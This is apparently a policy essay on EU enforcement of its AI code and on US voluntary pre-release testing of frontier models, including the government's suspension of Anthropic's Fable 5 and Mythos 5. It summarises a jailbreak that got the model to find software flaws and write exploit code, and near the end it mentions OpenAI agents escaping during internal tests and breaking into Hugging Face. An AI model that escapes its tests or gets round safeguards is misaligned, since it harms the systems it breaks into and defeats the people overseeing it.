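Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes an official statement that the final code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Bitkom, the German digital industry association, said in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the text had become simpler and closer to the Act, but it still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy.

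Both complaints have some merit, because legislators left many questions largely to the code's drafters, such as whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk and whether outsiders must test a model. Companies won several changes they asked for, including the removal of numerical targets, but lost on outside evaluation. The chairs also explained most of their changes to the second draft in writing. This achieved some of what notice and comment is supposed to, although the chairs answered groups of unnamed "respondents" and no court reviewed the answers.

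Participation has narrowed since the code was finished. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make sure companies apply the code consistently. Many practical questions about what the code means will probably come up in the taskforce, which other interested groups can't join by signing the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to fix problems or take a model off the market, and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, among others). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

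That may not be as few as it sounds. If 5 to 15 companies provide systemic-risk models, the unit has between two and seven people for each company. American workplace inspectors, by comparison, might visit the average employer once a century. But the companies have far more researchers and know their own models much better. *From Code to Compliance*, by the European think tank interface, argues that the code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

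The break-in at Hugging Face, a few weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, showed how much officials still depended on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Benifei's complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed that deadline, since a company can publish a blog post and still report on time.

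The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, from businesses that use the models and from whistleblowers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He describes supervision during the one-year grace period as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have used that year to check which rules apply to them, write their documentation, and either sign the code or meet the same duties another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

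The European Commission is also publishing guidance on the code itself. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, addresses Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. A developer might give these roles, respectively, to a board committee, the executive in charge of a model, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor.

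The report includes a detailed checklist. American banks largely ignored the leveraged-lending guidance until supervisors clarified it, so developers may act more on a checklist than on the commitment alone. But the checklist will be easy to satisfy on paper, because a company can quickly fill all four roles. The AI Office will learn whether the auditor has any influence only if it asks what happened the last time the auditor objected to a release.

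## The US voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, 2026

The US government asks AI developers to let it test powerful models before release. Congress has not given any agency general power to test AI models and take them off the market, a power the European Commission gained in August 2026. The US government began with agreements between companies and the Commerce Department. Since August 2026 it has also had a framework, which it has shown only to selected companies. President Trump's order creating the framework describes it as voluntary. Ten days after he signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to shut off two models, so it is unclear how free a company is to decline.

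### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which records what both sides intend but usually can't be enforced in court.

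The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and renegotiated the two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be capable of planning one, and evaluators want to find out what someone who bypassed the refusal could do.

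This is much closer scrutiny than NHTSA gave the safety reports on automated vehicles. CAISI's researchers can run the model themselves, so a company can't satisfy them with a written report alone. But outsiders learn little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

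The testing continued, but the government later became less open about it. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had removed details of the May agreements from its website without immediately explaining why (ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Wall Street Journal reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's new order (cited in Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

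### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen the country's cybersecurity and keep its lead in AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

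Under the framework, a company that has nearly finished a model can ask the government whether it is a *covered frontier model*, one whose cyber capabilities are above a threshold set through the benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before its wider release.

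The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order also leaves the most important question, which models count as covered frontier models, to the classified process. Tillipman notes that the order doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request, so officials could designate a model whose developer never volunteered.

A draft of the order proposed up to 90 days of access. Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Another worry was that voluntary review could turn into *de facto licensing*, where companies need official approval in practice although no law requires it. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours before the start, reportedly after phone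 calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed the 30-day version.

It contains a clause stating that the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June.

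### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, three days after releasing them, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

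According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive didn't give specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It replied that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute.

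On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, nearly three weeks after shutting it off. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and made it compulsory when the company refused.

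Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the jailbreak could do. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

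Anthropic worked with the government to train a new *classifier*, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its account calls for some caution. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, he didn't specify what they had tested or found.

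If Anthropic is right, the ban changed its safeguards but added little safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day 100 attackers try the Amazon technique and programmers make a million ordinary requests. If the new classifier stops 99 of the attackers and wrongly blocks an additional 0.2 per cent of the ordinary requests, it blocks 2,000 more ordinary requests a day, while the attackers can get the same help from another model. The classifier would be much more worthwhile if Fable were the only model that could do what the attackers wanted. Anthropic said on the evening of the ban that other models could do it too, and officials could have checked this by giving the same prompts to GPT-5.5.

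The ban probably influenced Anthropic's next promises more than the June order did. The company pledged to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work beside government testers, and to supply computing power for the testers' research. The June order asked for neither staff nor computing power. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at any time.

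Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own results, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Officials could use such a scale to state in advance how severe a jailbreak has to be before they act.

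### OpenAI's delayed release

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June.

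Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. OpenAI also objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others. It said it was cooperating because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

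The broad release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited for clearance before releasing the model widely. In practice, it treated the request much like a licensing requirement, though the administration can fairly reply that its order rules out preclearance and that a request is not a command.

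In OpenAI's own published tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The announcements and news reports describe a government request, a delay and a clearance, but no result from a government test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune. Some of these changes may have made the model safer, but without a list, outsiders cannot tell which ones did and which merely satisfied officials.

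### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It met industry representatives the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plan to publish the text and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

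OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials about the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the White House announced no agreements afterwards. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. CBS News reported that the framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September.

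The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) indicates that they revealed very little. In late October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite the government's September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

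*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. If the framework discourages such sharing, American models will get fewer independent checks, which could directly affect safety.

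Secrecy also removes one of the main benefits of guidance. Device makers can prepare early by following the FDA's drafts, but a start-up that wants to follow the White House framework can't find out what it recommends. Strauss's defence of guidance, that it shows the public how officials will use their discretion, doesn't apply to a text the public can't read. Outsiders would also struggle to ask a court whether officials are treating the text as a binding rule.

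### How federal buying could make testing compulsory

Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, argues that the strongest pressure to join will come from federal purchasing rather than anything resembling a licence. The big AI developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell it more, and a customer can set conditions that a regulator can't. She describes three ways voluntary testing could become a condition of federal sales.

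Congress could require it by statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document how accessible their products were, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain a separate version for the government, so the law changed the commercial market even though it didn't regulate that market.

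The president could also act without Congress. He issued an order against "woke AI" in 2025, and the White House budget office then told agencies how to apply it to purchases. The Department of Energy then directed its contracting officers to add an AI clause to relevant contracts, and suppliers that break the clause can lose the contract. The June order could become contract terms in a similar way. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued three days after the June order, already directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies.

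An individual agency could encourage participation in the testing framework without any new policy, by making it a minimum condition for bidders or by giving credit for it. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 5 points for companies whose models have been through the government's tests. A company that hasn't taken part earns 88 points for its product. A rival earns 85 for its product and 5 for participation, and wins with 90. The losing company will probably join before the next bid, even though nobody required it to.

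The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) shows how guidance can become a requirement. It started as budget office guidance for checking the security of cloud services. Agencies didn't want to repeat a difficult security review for every purchase, so they relied on the central one, and suppliers soon needed FedRAMP authorisation to sell cloud services to the government. Congress later wrote the programme into law. Few agencies could judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, so they also have reason to rely on central tests.

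The pressure could also reach developers that don't sell to the government. A contractor that builds software on another company's AI model may have to certify that the whole product meets federal terms. If the certificate is false, the contractor could be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that cheat the government, so it will want its AI supplier to accept the same terms.

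She made this forecast in June, before the framework was finished, and her examples are programmes that became requirements. But NHTSA's self-assessments are still voluntary, and Colorado dropped the NIST framework from its AI law. Defence contractors narrowed a cybersecurity programme and delayed it for years. Her argument is still persuasive when applied to the largest developers, because they already depend on the government's goodwill and agencies need some way to compare models.

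### Who gains and who loses

The largest developers helped shape the policy. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June order, and OpenAI said in June that it was working with the administration on the framework. They also publicly welcomed the order. Tillipman thinks they did so partly because they expected to help write its terms, and partly because supporting a voluntary system is a good way to argue against a compulsory one. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework. The EU's drafters also met developers separately, but they published their drafts, so other groups could object.

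The main features affect companies differently:

| Feature | Whom it probably helps | Whom it probably burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and threshold | Companies that officials have briefed | Developers who can't tell whether their model would be covered |
| Up to 30 days' government access | Federal cyber defenders | Companies that need to sell a new model quickly |
| Joint choice of early-access partners | The chosen partners, and the developer that helps choose them | The partners' competitors |
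| Possible credit in federal purchasing | Companies with tested models | New suppliers outside the process |
| No right of appeal under the order | Officials | Any developer they restrict, especially one they are in dispute with |

The same delay can cost a small company far more than a large one. During a 30-day review, an established developer can keep selling its previous model and loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought. A start-up with no other product and costs of $20 million a month spends $20 million with nothing to sell. A start-up may also lack staff with the security clearances needed to discuss a classified test.

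Control over early access could be valuable too. The companies that got GPT-5.6 on 26 June had it 13 days before their competitors. That head start is easier to defend for a partner that runs a power grid and needs to repair its systems than for one that sells business software and is a good customer of the developer. The public can't check why partners were chosen, because the selection criteria are secret, like the rest of the framework.

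How the framework treats *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, could matter even more to newcomers. If it exempts cheaper open models, their developers avoid the delay and their customers get new versions sooner. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, so an exemption would leave out some of the models where testing before release is most useful. If the framework covers them, a small developer could face a test designed in consultation with its biggest rivals.

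However, the only restrictions known so far have applied to the biggest developers. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for almost three weeks, while a small company's weaker model might never reach the threshold. The system therefore seems mainly to favour companies with good access to officials, rather than simply protecting large companies from small ones, though the largest companies usually have the best access.

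### The case for early access and confidential tests

Early access can give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find 50 serious flaws in software that hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can look for all 50. If the government and the software's makers get it 30 days earlier and fix 40, and hospitals install the fixes, attackers have only 10 left to find. The June order also created a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. It directed officials to help rural hospitals and small banks get access to covered models where appropriate.

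The Congressional Research Service agrees that such a review could catch dangers earlier but notes that it will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models on government systems also creates an attractive target for spies and thieves.

There is good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions and attackers could learn from the methods. But Tillipman argues that this doesn't justify hiding the standard too. For example, the government could announce that a model is covered if it breaks into more than 30 of 100 simulated company networks without human help, but keep the networks secret. Developers could then estimate where their models stood, and a judge could ask whether officials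 had applied the rule. A developer might try to keep a model's score at 30 or below, but that seems a smaller problem than letting officials change the threshold without anyone knowing.

She would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, with the NSA contributing secret details about threats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred to rely on CAISI's existing voluntary tests. Before the order, it wrote that developers could share models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new legal authority.

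The benchmark in the order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but could still help someone make a biological weapon. According to a report carried by the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety, judging by leaks. A review tied to a model's release might come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI agents escaped during the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face.

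### Critics on the left and right

Think tanks that seldom agree about regulation have both described the system as de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. A coalition from both sides has asked the White House to publish the framework.

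Their fear of political abuse has some basis in the government's dealings with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A court has temporarily blocked that designation. When the government then banned foreigners from using Fable, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

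The Center for American Progress accepts that the ban may have been legitimate. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about cyberattacks and weren't only targeting Anthropic. But OpenAI got a negotiated delay while Anthropic got a ban, and outsiders can't judge whether the difference reflected the models, OpenAI's greater willingness to cooperate or a grudge. Officials could address such suspicions by publishing a reason for each restriction, as Parrillo recommends for exceptions, and leaving out classified details.

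The center also imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back one company's release while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The James Madison Institute, on the other side of politics, similarly warns that even a well-intentioned choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

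A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has few good options. The June order creates no right enforceable in court. A company could challenge the terms of a federal contract, but a court might never examine the classified benchmark behind them. It could also challenge an export control, and Anthropic might have had a good case. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export-control law is awkward to apply to restrictions on model access. The category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

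Anthropic complied with the directive the same evening, and the controls lasted 18 days, less time than many lawsuits take to get a first ruling. A government with a weak legal case can therefore still delay a release, even though Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible legal basis. A company that needs its model back will often find it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

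Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the current arrangement with public rules. Under the center's proposal, the president could temporarily restrict a dangerous model but would have to disclose the action, and the company could challenge it in court. Such a law would be of little use to a company in Anthropic's position unless it also set a short deadline for the judge to rule.
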